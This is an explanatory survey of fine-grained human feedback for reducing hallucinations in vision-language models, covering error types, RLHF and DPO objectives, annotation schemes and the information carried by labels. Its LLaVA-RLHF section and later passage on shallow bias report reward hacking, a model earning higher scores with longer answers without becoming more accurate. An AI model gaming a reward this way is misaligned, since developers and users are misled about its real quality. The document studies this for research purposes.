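# Fine-grained human feedback for aligning vision-language models

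## Image descriptions, their errors and the usual way of training on human judgements

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and writes text. When asked to describe a photograph in detail, it usually writes a paragraph in which most statements are true and a few are false. Fine-grained human feedback is a way to train these models to make fewer false statements. People judge or correct individual parts of a description, often sentence by sentence, and developers use this feedback to train the model. The method is a variation on a more common one, in which people compare two whole descriptions and pick the better one.

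Take an invented example. A photograph shows a woman cooking, and a model describes it in six sentences:

> (1) A woman stands at a kitchen counter, slicing carrots on a wooden board. (2) She wears a green apron. (3) Behind her, a steel kettle sits on the stove. (4) Three white mugs hang from hooks on the wall. (5) A black cat sleeps on the windowsill. (6) Daylight comes in through the window.

The fifth of these statements is false, and the other five are true. The photograph shows a potted fern on the windowsill and no cat. A statement that the image does not support is called a hallucination. Leaving out the windowsill would instead have lowered the description's coverage (the share of what is in the image that the description mentions) without making anything in it false.

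### Why models hallucinate

Many vision-language models consist of an image encoder joined to a language model. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* that learning a mapping between two existing models often takes less computing than training both from scratch. In the Qwen 2.5 VL family, as summarised in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder turns patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A small network converts these vectors, and the language model then takes them as input in the same way as the vectors for words.

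The model then writes as any language model does. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. None of these steps compares a finished sentence with the image. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes this process as a series of states and actions, in which the state is the image, the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the choice of the next token.

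A word can get into a description because it suits the text, even if it doesn't match the image. For example, a model may write that a cat is sleeping on a windowsill because cats often do so in the prose it learned from. Researchers call this the language prior, and its influence seems to grow as a description goes on. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) compared, step by step, the probabilities that a model computed with and without the image. As the text got longer, the two sets quickly became more similar, meaning that the image made less difference, and hallucinations became more frequent. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, automatically counted the errors in 1,500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 4.12% in the first sentence to 6.81% in the second, 9.74%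 in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onwards.

Attention weights, which measure how much each part of the input contributes to the next token, provide similar evidence. In the same model, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) found that the object words with the least attention to the image were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 9–12% for words with more. However, these are correlations in one fairly old model. A model may also name large, obvious objects first and small, doubtful ones later, in which case some of the rise would happen anyway.

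Training data also introduces errors. The original LLaVA learned from about 150,000 conversations that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without access to the images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that some of these conversations therefore contained hallucinations. They also suspect that imitating example answers teaches a model to guess, because whoever writes the answers cannot tell which details the model can make out. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) also point to noisy web text and to the random cropping of training images, which can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions.

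*HalLoc* (2025) sorts the errors into four types. An object hallucination is something that is not in the image (the cat). An attribute hallucination gives a single object a wrong property (a red apron), a relationship hallucination misstates how two objects relate (a kettle under the mugs), and a scene hallucination mistakes the setting (a laboratory instead of the kitchen). Other researchers count wrong numbers separately. When annotators corrected about 1,400 outputs of a 2023 model for Yu and colleagues, 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), by Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, also covers newer models, and attribute errors are the most common type for many models. This is only a hint that the mix of errors has shifted, because the two projects used different categories.

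Hallucinations have become less frequent. Annotators for Saito and colleagues found one in 26.6% of the sentences written by an older model, ShareGPT, and in 6.5% of those written by GPT-5. Even at the lower rate, about a third of GPT-5's six-sentence descriptions would contain at least one hallucination if errors occurred independently across sentences (1 − 0.935⁶ ≈ 0.33).

### Training on comparisons

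The standard way of training on human judgements comes from text models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good example answers token by token.

In the second phase the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Write $x$ for the image and prompt together, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r_\phi$ for the reward model's score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the annotator prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to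 1. Training then minimises the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected comparisons $\mathcal{D}$. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is two points ahead it drops to 0.13, and if it is two points behind it rises to 2.13. Only the gap counts. Add ten points to both scores and nothing changes, so the loss does not distinguish a pair of good descriptions from a pair of bad ones.

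The third phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. It also keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

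The reward is a single number for the whole text, even though the model chose each token separately. If the kitchen description gets a low score, training can't tell from that score alone that the cat was the mistake. Fine-grained feedback tries to remove this difficulty. Working out which part of an output led to the reward or penalty is called credit assignment. With whole-text scores, training can only do this statistically, over many examples in which cats, kettles and aprons appear in different combinations.

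### Best-of-n sampling and DPO

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Best-of-n sampling is one of two common ways to avoid it. The model writes $n$ descriptions without any further training, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for image descriptions with $n$ = 16 and $n$ = 64, as an approximation of what reinforcement learning would achieve with the same reward model. The KL divergence of the selected descriptions from the model's ordinary output is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64.

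Selecting more strongly for a reward model's score does not always improve the output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested this with text models, using one large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its labels. As optimisation against a smaller model continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, that score followed $d(a-bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so it peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. Smaller models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which the true reward falls as the measured reward rises, and notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods with no separate reward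 model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is such a method. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement-learning objective above and show that the model which maximises it, $\pi^*$, satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and image. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What is left, with the model in training put in place of $\pi^*$, serves as the score of a text:

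$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Putting this score into the pairwise loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

As before, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the frozen model's probability for the same text, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected texts, $\beta$ controls the drift, $\sigma$ is the squeezing function and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the comparisons $\mathcal{D}$. Each update makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and plain DPO gives every token the same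 weight. If the kitchen description is rejected, training therefore lowers the probability of the true sentence about the apron along with the false one about the cat.

Developers now combine these methods. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then distillation from a stronger model, then reinforcement learning. *InternVL3.5* (2025) combines training on existing outputs, a category that includes DPO, with reinforcement learning on fresh ones. It uses both because training on existing outputs is often more efficient but generally has a lower performance ceiling.

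### LLaVA-RLHF

In 2023, Sun and colleagues applied the three-phase pipeline to images and produced LLaVA-RLHF, by their account the first vision-language model trained this way. They collected 10,000 comparisons of whole responses from crowdworkers for about $3,000. The workers first answered "Which response has fewer hallucinations in terms of the given image?" and, if the responses tied, chose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect.

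An example from the workers' instructions shows how much such a label leaves out. Of two descriptions of a crowded shopping street, the first mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles that are not there, and the second mentions a man holding an umbrella when nobody is. The instructions explain these errors, but the label records only that the second description has fewer hallucinations. In another example, the label marks the first response as better, while the explanation beneath it lists an error in the first and none in the second. This is presumably a mistake, and it could not have been noticed from the label alone.

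The training ran into reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without people judging it to be better. In a version with 7 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of conversation and description, from 86.3 to 93.4. The score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions aimed at hallucination, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the model writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. To address it, they gave the reward model extra facts, both during its training and when it scored answers. For general questions, these were five reference captions of the image. A caption that mentions a fern on the windowsill gives the reward model a better chance of marking down the cat. They also penalised length, and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The scores rose to 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench,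 but because several things changed at once, it is hard to tell how much the captions contributed.

LLaVA-RLHF did not reduce the share of MMHal-Bench answers containing a hallucination compared with the supervised models. The share went from 67% to 68% for the smaller model and from 55% to 57% for the larger, a difference of one or two answers. GPT-4 graded the answers from text alone, and Yu and colleagues later found it unreliable for detecting hallucinations on this test. LLaVA-RLHF is therefore better evidence that the pipeline can run on images than that comparing whole responses fixes hallucination. It still became the baseline for part-by-part methods.

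### From whole descriptions to parts

The idea of judging parts of a response came from two lines of work in 2023. Wu and colleagues trained reward models for text on judgements of sentences and shorter passages, and Lightman and colleagues rewarded single steps of mathematical solutions.

An overall rating judges a whole image description at once, either with a score or by a choice between two descriptions. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *ViGoR* that a single score is ambiguous when a description contains both true and false sentences, first for the annotator who gives it and then for the reward model that learns from it. Yu and colleagues argue that comparisons have a similar problem. When each description has its own merits and flaws, annotators often cannot agree on which is better, and even a clear winner does not show what the right description would have been.

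Researchers have tried three finer levels of feedback. For the kitchen description they come out like this:

| Level | What the annotator returns | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | This description is worse than the other one | Sun and colleagues |
| Sentence-level rating | Sentence 5 is wrong, the other five are right | Yan and colleagues |
| Segment label | "A black cat sleeps" is inaccurate, the rest is accurate | Gunjal and colleagues |
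| Correction | "A black cat sleeps" becomes "A potted fern stands", the rest stays | Yu and colleagues |

A segment is a marked stretch of words, usually shorter than a sentence, with its own label. To correct a description, the annotator rewrites only the wrong segment. The old and new descriptions then form the kind of pair DPO needs, and they differ only in the cat and the fern.

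## What annotators are asked to do

An annotator labels the kitchen description by checking each statement against the photograph. Projects differ a good deal in what they have the annotator record, and that record limits which mistakes can later be identified from the training data.

### Marking the wrong words

In 2023, Gunjal and colleagues built a set of labelled descriptions called M-HalDetect. They took 4,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and had the model InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each. They chose the photographs from COCO's validation part, because a model that had trained on the rest might simply repeat text it had learned. Annotators then went through the 16,000 descriptions and sorted segments into four classes:

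- accurate: the objects are in the image, and their properties and relationships are right
- inaccurate: an object is missing from the image or the description of it is wrong
- analysis: the text interprets the scene or reasons about it
- unsure: a last resort for segments that fit nowhere else

One sentence may contain several segments. If the model describes a real object but gets its size wrong, the annotator marks only the word for the size as inaccurate. When a sentence would need many marks, annotators may leave a few words unmarked, and every unmarked word counts as accurate. This saves work on stock openings such as "The image features". It also means an overlooked hallucination looks the same as a statement the annotator checked and found true.

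Ten annotators did the labelling on a platform run by Scale AI, the company where Gunjal and colleagues worked. To qualify, each annotator had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks.

For *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) recruited a larger and less selected group of 211 people on a public crowdsourcing platform, with no restrictions on background or country. They discarded responses that looked suspicious. The resulting data set, VisionHall, contains 6,854 descriptions by twelve models, averaging 174 words each. Annotators clicked on each wrong word and gave it one of six error types: object, attribute, number, spatial relation, text visible in the image, or fact (such as the wrong name for a person). After a pilot with 200 samples turned up many wrong numbers and grammatical mistakes, the researchers added the number type and told annotators to ignore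 grammar.

The marks in VisionHall are short. On average, a wrong object takes up 1.5 words, a wrong number 1.2 and a wrong fact 3.0.

### Judging each sentence

For ViGoR, Yan and colleagues hired 15 professional annotators to judge 15,440 image descriptions from LLaVA, one sentence at a time. If a sentence contains an error, the annotator picks its type from a list: an object that is not there, a wrong attribute, a wrong relationship between objects, a wrong location or an unreasonable conjecture. The annotator also judges whether the sentence is creative, meaning it offers a thoughtful and reasonable interpretation of the image. Finally, the annotator assesses the whole description's level of detail and lists what it leaves out.

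The researchers first tried photographs from ADE20K, a collection of varied and fairly complex scenes. They found that these put a very high mental load on annotators, so they switched to simpler photographs from COCO. Checking every sentence evidently becomes hard when a photograph contains a lot, even for professionals with detailed instructions and many worked examples.

HalDec-Bench, which Saito and colleagues published in March 2026, has simpler labels. Annotators mark a sentence correct if it describes the image accurately, incorrect if any part of it does not, and unknown if the image doesn't show enough to tell. The published set leaves out the unknown sentences and has about 104,300 in total, of which 87,500 are correct and 16,800 incorrect.

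About 93,000 of these sentences come from descriptions written by ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The other 11,000 come from prompts for image generators, and for these the annotators checked whether the generated picture matched the prompt. When a sentence was incorrect, annotators also marked the wrong segment and chose an error type.

### Rewriting the wrong passage

Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct responses from a model called Muffin. They collected about 1,400 prompts for the model, some from an existing training set and some written by GPT-4. After correction, the responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or roughly one correction every 24 words.

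An annotator has to do more to correct an error than to mark it. Anyone who sees that there is no cat can mark the cat as wrong, but correcting it also requires recognising the fern. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the models misread a clock, so the annotator has to work out the right time. A correction can also change how much the description covers. If the windowsill were empty, there would be nothing to replace the cat with, and the simplest correction would be to delete the sentence.

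Another 5.3% of the corrections concerned actions, and 6.8% fell into no particular type. In VisionHall, 41.6% of the marks are for object errors, almost the same share as in the corrections, but 31.1% are for attribute errors, three times the share in the corrections. Here too the models and categories differ, so neither set of shares is a reliable guide to what models get wrong in general.

In their account of the data collection, Yu and colleagues do not say how many annotators there were or how the corrections were checked. These omissions matter because a bad correction does more damage than a bad mark, since it puts a new false statement into the text that the model should learn to prefer.

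### Grading the whole response

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use "fine-grained" to mean detailed ratings of whole responses, rather than feedback on parts of a text. More than 50 annotators, supported by eight experts, assessed responses to about 30,000 questions and requests about images and videos. They graded each response on five-step scales for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, with a short written reason. They then ranked the responses to each request and explained the ranking. The experts checked the work at intervals, and annotators redid low-quality samples. This produced more than 120,000 comparisons.

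If all the responses are equally poor, the annotator writes a correct one, and if they are equally good, the annotator makes a worse version by adding a deliberate error. Adding an error produces a pair much like one of Yu and colleagues' corrections, since the two texts can differ only in the altered passage. However, because a person made up the error, it may not resemble the errors that models make.

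The grades can be hard to apply to a long description. On the faithfulness scale, the lowest grade, "severely inaccurate", covers any reference to an object that does not exist. The next grade up is for descriptions that are mostly correct but have some inaccurate details. The kitchen description fits both. Its annotator would probably identify the error by naming the cat in the written reason, but someone would have to interpret that free text before using it on single sentences.

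### The kitchen description under six schemes

Applied to the kitchen description, the published instructions would lead to roughly these labels:

| Project | Sentence 5 (the cat) | The other five sentences | The whole description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | "A black cat sleeps" is inaccurate, "on the windowsill" is accurate | Accurate | No label |
| Wada and colleagues | "cat" is an object error, perhaps along with "black" and "sleeps" | No marks | No label |
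| Yan and colleagues | Contains an object that is not there | No errors, probably not creative | Fairly detailed, but the fern is missing |
| Saito and colleagues | Incorrect, with an error of type "object" or "illusion" | Correct | No label |
| Yu and colleagues | "A black cat sleeps" becomes "A potted fern stands" | Unchanged | No label |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mentioned in the written reason | No label | Three grades and a place in the ranking |

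### Partly wrong sentences

The table uses "perhaps" and "or" in places because the instructions leave room for choice. In an example from Wada and colleagues' instructions, the description mentions "a red apple" but the image shows a book and no apples, and the annotator should select the word "apple". By analogy, the annotator would click only on "cat". But Wada and colleagues also want a description to be repairable by replacing only the marked words, and replacing "cat" alone gives "A black fern sleeps on the windowsill". By that standard, "black" and "sleeps" need marks as well.

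The error types cause a similar problem. Saito and colleagues define an object error as misidentifying something, such as calling a dog a cat, and an illusion as describing something that is not there at all. The text and the photograph don't show whether the model mistook the fern for a cat or made the cat up, so two careful annotators could easily choose different types.

Such cases are one reason why Saito and colleagues made the sentence their main unit. They consider annotators' judgements about segments more subjective than those about sentences, and add that a sentence label already makes the exact error easier to find. Suppose the kitchen description said "Four white mugs hang from hooks on the wall", when there are three. One annotator might mark "Four" and another "Four white mugs", but both would say that the sentence is incorrect. When Gunjal and colleagues looked into disagreements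 over their own labels, they found that some people had flagged only the wrong attribute and others the whole phrase.

But a sentence-level rating also covers the white mugs and the hooks, which are real. How much this matters depends on how errors are spread within sentences. In M-HalDetect, most sentences with an error were either entirely wrong or wrong in just a few words. A sentence-level rating loses little when the whole sentence is about a cat that doesn't exist, but it mislabels most of the words in the sentence about the mugs.

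Errors can also depend on one another. Wada and colleagues point out that a model that mentions apples not in the image may then misstate where they are. If the kitchen description continued with "The cat's tail hangs over the sink", annotators working sentence by sentence would mark two sentences wrong, although the second error follows from the first. An annotator who corrects the cat to a fern also has to change the later sentence.

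### Interpretation and fact

Models often comment on what they describe. One M-HalDetect description states that a snowboarder "appears to be enjoying the winter weather". An equivalent for the kitchen would be "She seems to be preparing a meal for her family", which the photograph makes plausible but does not confirm.

Gunjal and colleagues' rules class the sentence as analysis if it is plausible and as inaccurate if it is not. Yan and colleagues' annotators would either credit it as creative or reject it as an unreasonable conjecture. VisionHall has no class for interpretation, so the annotator would presumably leave the sentence alone. For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues reduced the problem before annotation by telling the models, in some prompts, to describe only what is clearly visible, to keep aesthetic remarks to a minimum or to avoid emotional language.

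The line between fact and interpretation is hard to draw. Gunjal and colleagues found that confusion between the "accurate" and "analysis" labels was one of the two main sources of disagreement. The problem comes up often because InstructBLIP tended to end its descriptions with a comment on the scene. How interpretations are treated matters a lot for training. If they count as errors, the model learns to avoid them, and if they count as accurate, it can earn a good score by commenting on the scene instead of describing it.

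### Details that nobody can check

Annotators can't always tell whether a statement is true. The model's description might include a brand name on the kettle that is too small to read, or a claim that the room smells of coffee. Under Saito and colleagues' rules, annotators mark a sentence as unknown if it describes an object too small to recognise or a property that no photograph can show, such as smell or wind.

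The projects handle these labels differently. Saito and colleagues exclude unknown sentences from their data. When Gunjal and colleagues turn their segment labels into sentence labels, they count a sentence with an unsure segment as inaccurate, so "inaccurate" in their data sometimes means "impossible to verify". Training on such labels discourages a model from giving details that people can't confirm, including true ones. That may be what a developer wants, particularly if the alternative is a model that guesses at brand names.

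### What the description leaves out

Annotators following the M-HalDetect, VisionHall or HalDec-Bench instructions label only what is in the text, so if the model had not mentioned the steel kettle, they could not have recorded the omission. Corrections would also miss the omission if annotators changed only what was wrong.

Yan and colleagues address omissions in the overall judgement, where annotators list missing elements. In MM-RLHF, a response that is "somewhat helpful but may lack important information" gets the middle grade for helpfulness. Both methods assess the description as a whole rather than sentence by sentence. Annotators must also judge what is worth mentioning, with little guidance from the photograph. A kitchen contains hundreds of visible things, and most readers would not miss details such as the hooks.

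### Agreement and checking

Few papers report how often people agree on such labels, and the ViGoR and ZINA papers give no figures. Gunjal and colleagues ran a small test with ten images and four descriptions of each. Two of the researchers labelled the descriptions independently and gave the same label to 83.0% of the words. The researchers' labels matched those of the hired annotators for 81.1% of the words. The small difference suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the task itself rather than from careless work.

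These percentages look better than they are, because people who label mostly accurate text will often agree by luck. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person labelled 70% of the words accurate, 15% inaccurate and 15% analysis, and did so at random. They would still agree on $0.7^2+0.15^2+0.15^2=53.5\%$ of the words. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, takes the agreement beyond this level as a fraction of the most that was possible:

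$$\kappa=\frac{0.830-0.535}{1-0.535}\approx 0.63.$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The true value depends on the mix of labels in the ten images, but it must be lower than 0.83. Gunjal and colleagues expected that a reward model trained on their data could not much exceed the same range of accuracy.

Saito and colleagues report more extensive checking than the other teams do. They began with five annotators and a pilot of 100 images, reviewed all the results and dropped the annotators who fell short. The rest received between 1,000 and 2,000 images each. The researchers inspected every batch of about 200 images, and annotators had to redo any inadequate batch before continuing. Several people then voted on each label, with trusted annotators' votes given more weight. The researchers reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator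 or any two annotators called incorrect, and they also settled ambiguous cases.

At the end, the researchers re-examined 539 sentences from 100 images and found 97% of the labels to be right, which leaves about 16 wrong. This check was done by the same people who built the data set, and most of the sentences were easy because they contained no error. The researchers had already reviewed the sentences that annotators flagged, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to be hallucinations that nobody noticed. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, about 87 of its sentences were labeled "incorrect". If all 16 mistakes were missed hallucinations, the process would have missed 16 of 103, or about one in six. The published figures do not show how the mistakes were distributed.

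### From labels to training

People can do this work in quantity, and with reasonable consistency on simple photographs. The work gets harder as models improve. At the error rates in HalDec-Bench, annotators read about four sentences by ShareGPT for every hallucination they find, and about fifteen by GPT-5. Saito and colleagues note that the errors of advanced models are often easy to miss at first glance. Only about 145 of their 2,228 labelled sentences by GPT-5 are incorrect, which is not much material for learning what GPT-5 gets wrong.

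Annotation records cannot show whether training on the labels makes a model more accurate. One reason is that the labels apply to the outputs of particular models. All the descriptions in M-HalDetect come from InstructBLIP, and all of Yu and colleagues' corrections are to responses by Muffin. Yan and colleagues labelled the outputs of a single version of LLaVA, and they warn that a model with different failings may need new labels. Their labels also come from the simpler COCO photographs, but they later trained LLaVA on descriptions of the complex ADE20K scenes that had overloaded the annotators. HalDec-Bench covers newer models, but it is meant for testing automatic hallucination detectors.

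Agreement between annotators is not a good measure of how useful their feedback is for training. Two annotators who mark "Four" and "Four white mugs" disagree on two words out of three, but converting their marks into sentence labels removes the difference. If neither counts the mugs, they agree perfectly, and the model is rewarded for a wrong number.

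## What part-by-part labels convey and what they cost

An annotator can choose between two descriptions with one click, but needs many clicks to rate every sentence. Whether the extra work pays off depends on how much more a developer learns from it and on what it costs. The usual unit of information is the bit. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If one answer is more likely than the other, the question yields less on average. With a probability $p$ of "yes", the yield is

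$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This gives 1 bit when $p=0.5$, 0.47 bits when $p=0.1$ and 0 bits when the answer is certain. A choice between two descriptions therefore conveys at most one bit, however long the descriptions are.

### Bits per description

Saito and colleagues do not calculate how informative their labels are, but their counts allow a rough estimate if errors occur independently in each sentence. ShareGPT's descriptions average 8.8 sentences, and 26.6% of the sentences are wrong, so the chance that a whole description is free of errors is $0.734^{8.8}$, or about 7%. If an annotator labels each description only as "flawless" or "not flawless", the answer is nearly always "not flawless", so the label carries only about 0.35 bits. A rating of one sentence carries $H(0.266)\approx 0.84$ bits, and ratings of all 8.8 sentences carry about 7.4 bits, 21 times as much as the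 single label for the whole description.

GPT-5 writes 4.5 sentences per description, and 6.5% of its sentences are wrong. At that rate, about 74% of its descriptions would be flawless. A single label for the whole description then carries 0.83 bits and the sentence ratings together carry 1.6, so the advantage of rating sentences shrinks from a factor of 21 to a factor of about two.

The same calculation for all ten models that described photographs for HalDec-Bench gives:

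| Model | Wrong sentences | Sentences per description | Flawless descriptions (estimate) | Bits from "flawless or not" | Bits from sentence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 8.8 | 7% | 0.35 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 6.9 | 23% | 0.78 | 4.9 |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 31% | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2 | 11.2% | 7.9 | 39% | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 4.7 | 61% | 0.96 | 2.2 |
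| CogVLM | 8.5% | 3.7 | 72% | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 | 58% | 0.98 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.8% | 5.2 | 66% | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 | 67% | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 74% | 0.83 | 1.6 |

The error rates come from Saito and colleagues' published table of counts. Their text gives 6.5% for Gemini 3 Pro instead of 7.6%, which would make little difference here.

Part of the decline comes from length. If GPT-5 wrote 8.8 sentences at the same error rate, the sentence ratings would carry 3.1 bits. The rest comes from accuracy, and that part of the decline will continue as models improve. For a model that wrote five sentences and got 2% of them wrong, the single label would carry 0.46 bits and the sentence ratings 0.71. Most of its descriptions would be flawless, and sentence ratings add to the single label only when there is an error to locate.

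An annotator who compares two descriptions reads both but gives only one answer, which carries at most one bit. Rating every sentence in both would carry up to 14.7 bits for ShareGPT descriptions and 3.1 bits for GPT-5 descriptions. In about 55% of GPT-5 pairs, neither description would contain an error, so the annotator would have to choose based on something other than accuracy.

The table's figures for sentence ratings are upper limits, because errors are not really independent. All the models in HalDec-Bench make the fewest errors in the first sentence, which tends to summarise the scene. The models that describe photographs tend to make the most in the second to fourth sentences, and fewer again after the sixth, where closing remarks are common. This pattern makes the ratings easier to guess and so less informative. If half of GPT-5's sentences were never wrong and the other half were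 wrong 13% of the time, the average rating would carry 0.28 bits instead of 0.35. Errors that lead to further errors have the same effect, as when a model mentions a cat that isn't there and then describes its tail. The ratings still carry at least as much information as the "flawless or not" label, because anyone who has them can work out that label.

### Why more bits need not mean better training

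Annotators' mistakes reduce the information in each label. Suppose they missed one in six of GPT-5's wrong sentences, the worst case estimated above for HalDec-Bench, and never marked a true sentence as wrong. Each rating would then carry 0.26 bits about whether the sentence was true, instead of 0.35. Comparisons can lose far more. If annotators picked the better of two descriptions three times out of four, each choice would carry 0.19 bits about which one was better, instead of 1 bit.

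Correct information can also be of little use. Once an annotator has marked the cat in the kitchen description as wrong, replacing it with a fern conveys much more information. If a thousand objects were equally likely to be on the windowsill, naming the right one would convey about 10 bits, more than rating every sentence of a typical ShareGPT description. But nearly all of those bits concern one windowsill in one photograph. A general tendency to name only visible things would help with other photographs, and the bit count does not measure how much of that tendency a model learns.

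The labels must also describe something that matters. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this for models that generate images from text, using an artificial standard of quality based on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Reward models that learned from labels on those three attributes predicted the standard better than one that learned only from the overall verdict. Labels on other attributes made the predictions much worse. Another model supplied all these labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about human annotators, but it shows that detailed labels can be worse than a single verdict if they describe the wrong things. This risk is lower for ratings of a sentence's accuracy, since a false statement is almost always a fault in a description, than for additional questions such as whether the sentence is creative.

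### What separates two descriptions

Bit counts also treat information about accuracy and information about style alike. Yu and colleagues base their case for corrections on this distinction. They write the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected description as

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n.$$

Here $Y_p$ is what people truly prefer, such as the absence of a false statement. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that correlate with the preferred texts but are unrelated to the judgement. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording.

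Suppose a second model describes the kitchen without mentioning a cat, and the annotator prefers that description. The cat's absence belongs to $Y_p$. The second description may also say "preparing vegetables" where the first says "slicing carrots", a difference that belongs to $Y_n$. If the preferred descriptions in the data set are usually longer, their length belongs to $Y_s$. Random wording differences hide the useful signal, so training needs more examples, but they don't push training in a wrong direction. Shallow bias is more harmful because the model can earn reward by copying it. This may be why Sun and colleagues got longer but no more accurate answers from ordinary reinforcement learning.

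A correction removes most of this clutter. In the 49-word kitchen description, changing "A black cat sleeps" to "A potted fern stands" alters three words. The 37 words before the change cancel when DPO compares the two texts, because they are the same in both and any model gives them the same probability. The nine words after the change do not cancel exactly, because the words before them differ.

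Yu and colleagues use the equation to sort differences into three parts, but they do not estimate how large each part is in real comparisons. Their claim that corrections exclude shallow bias is too strong, because corrections leave a bias whenever annotators' edits have something in common besides being true. For example, a model can learn to be brief if annotators often delete doubtful details, which makes the preferred texts shorter, or to hedge if they often add "appears to".

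Human wording may itself be recognisable. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked people to write answers about images that contained deliberate mistakes, and mixed them with answers from five models. They then used a simple classifier to predict each answer's source from short sequences of characters and words alone. Its F1 score for the human answers was 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the language (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and has a maximum of 1). Software can therefore detect a human style without looking at the image. However, two of the five models were about as easy to recognise, and the study tested whole answers, which reveal much more about their source than a three-word correction does.

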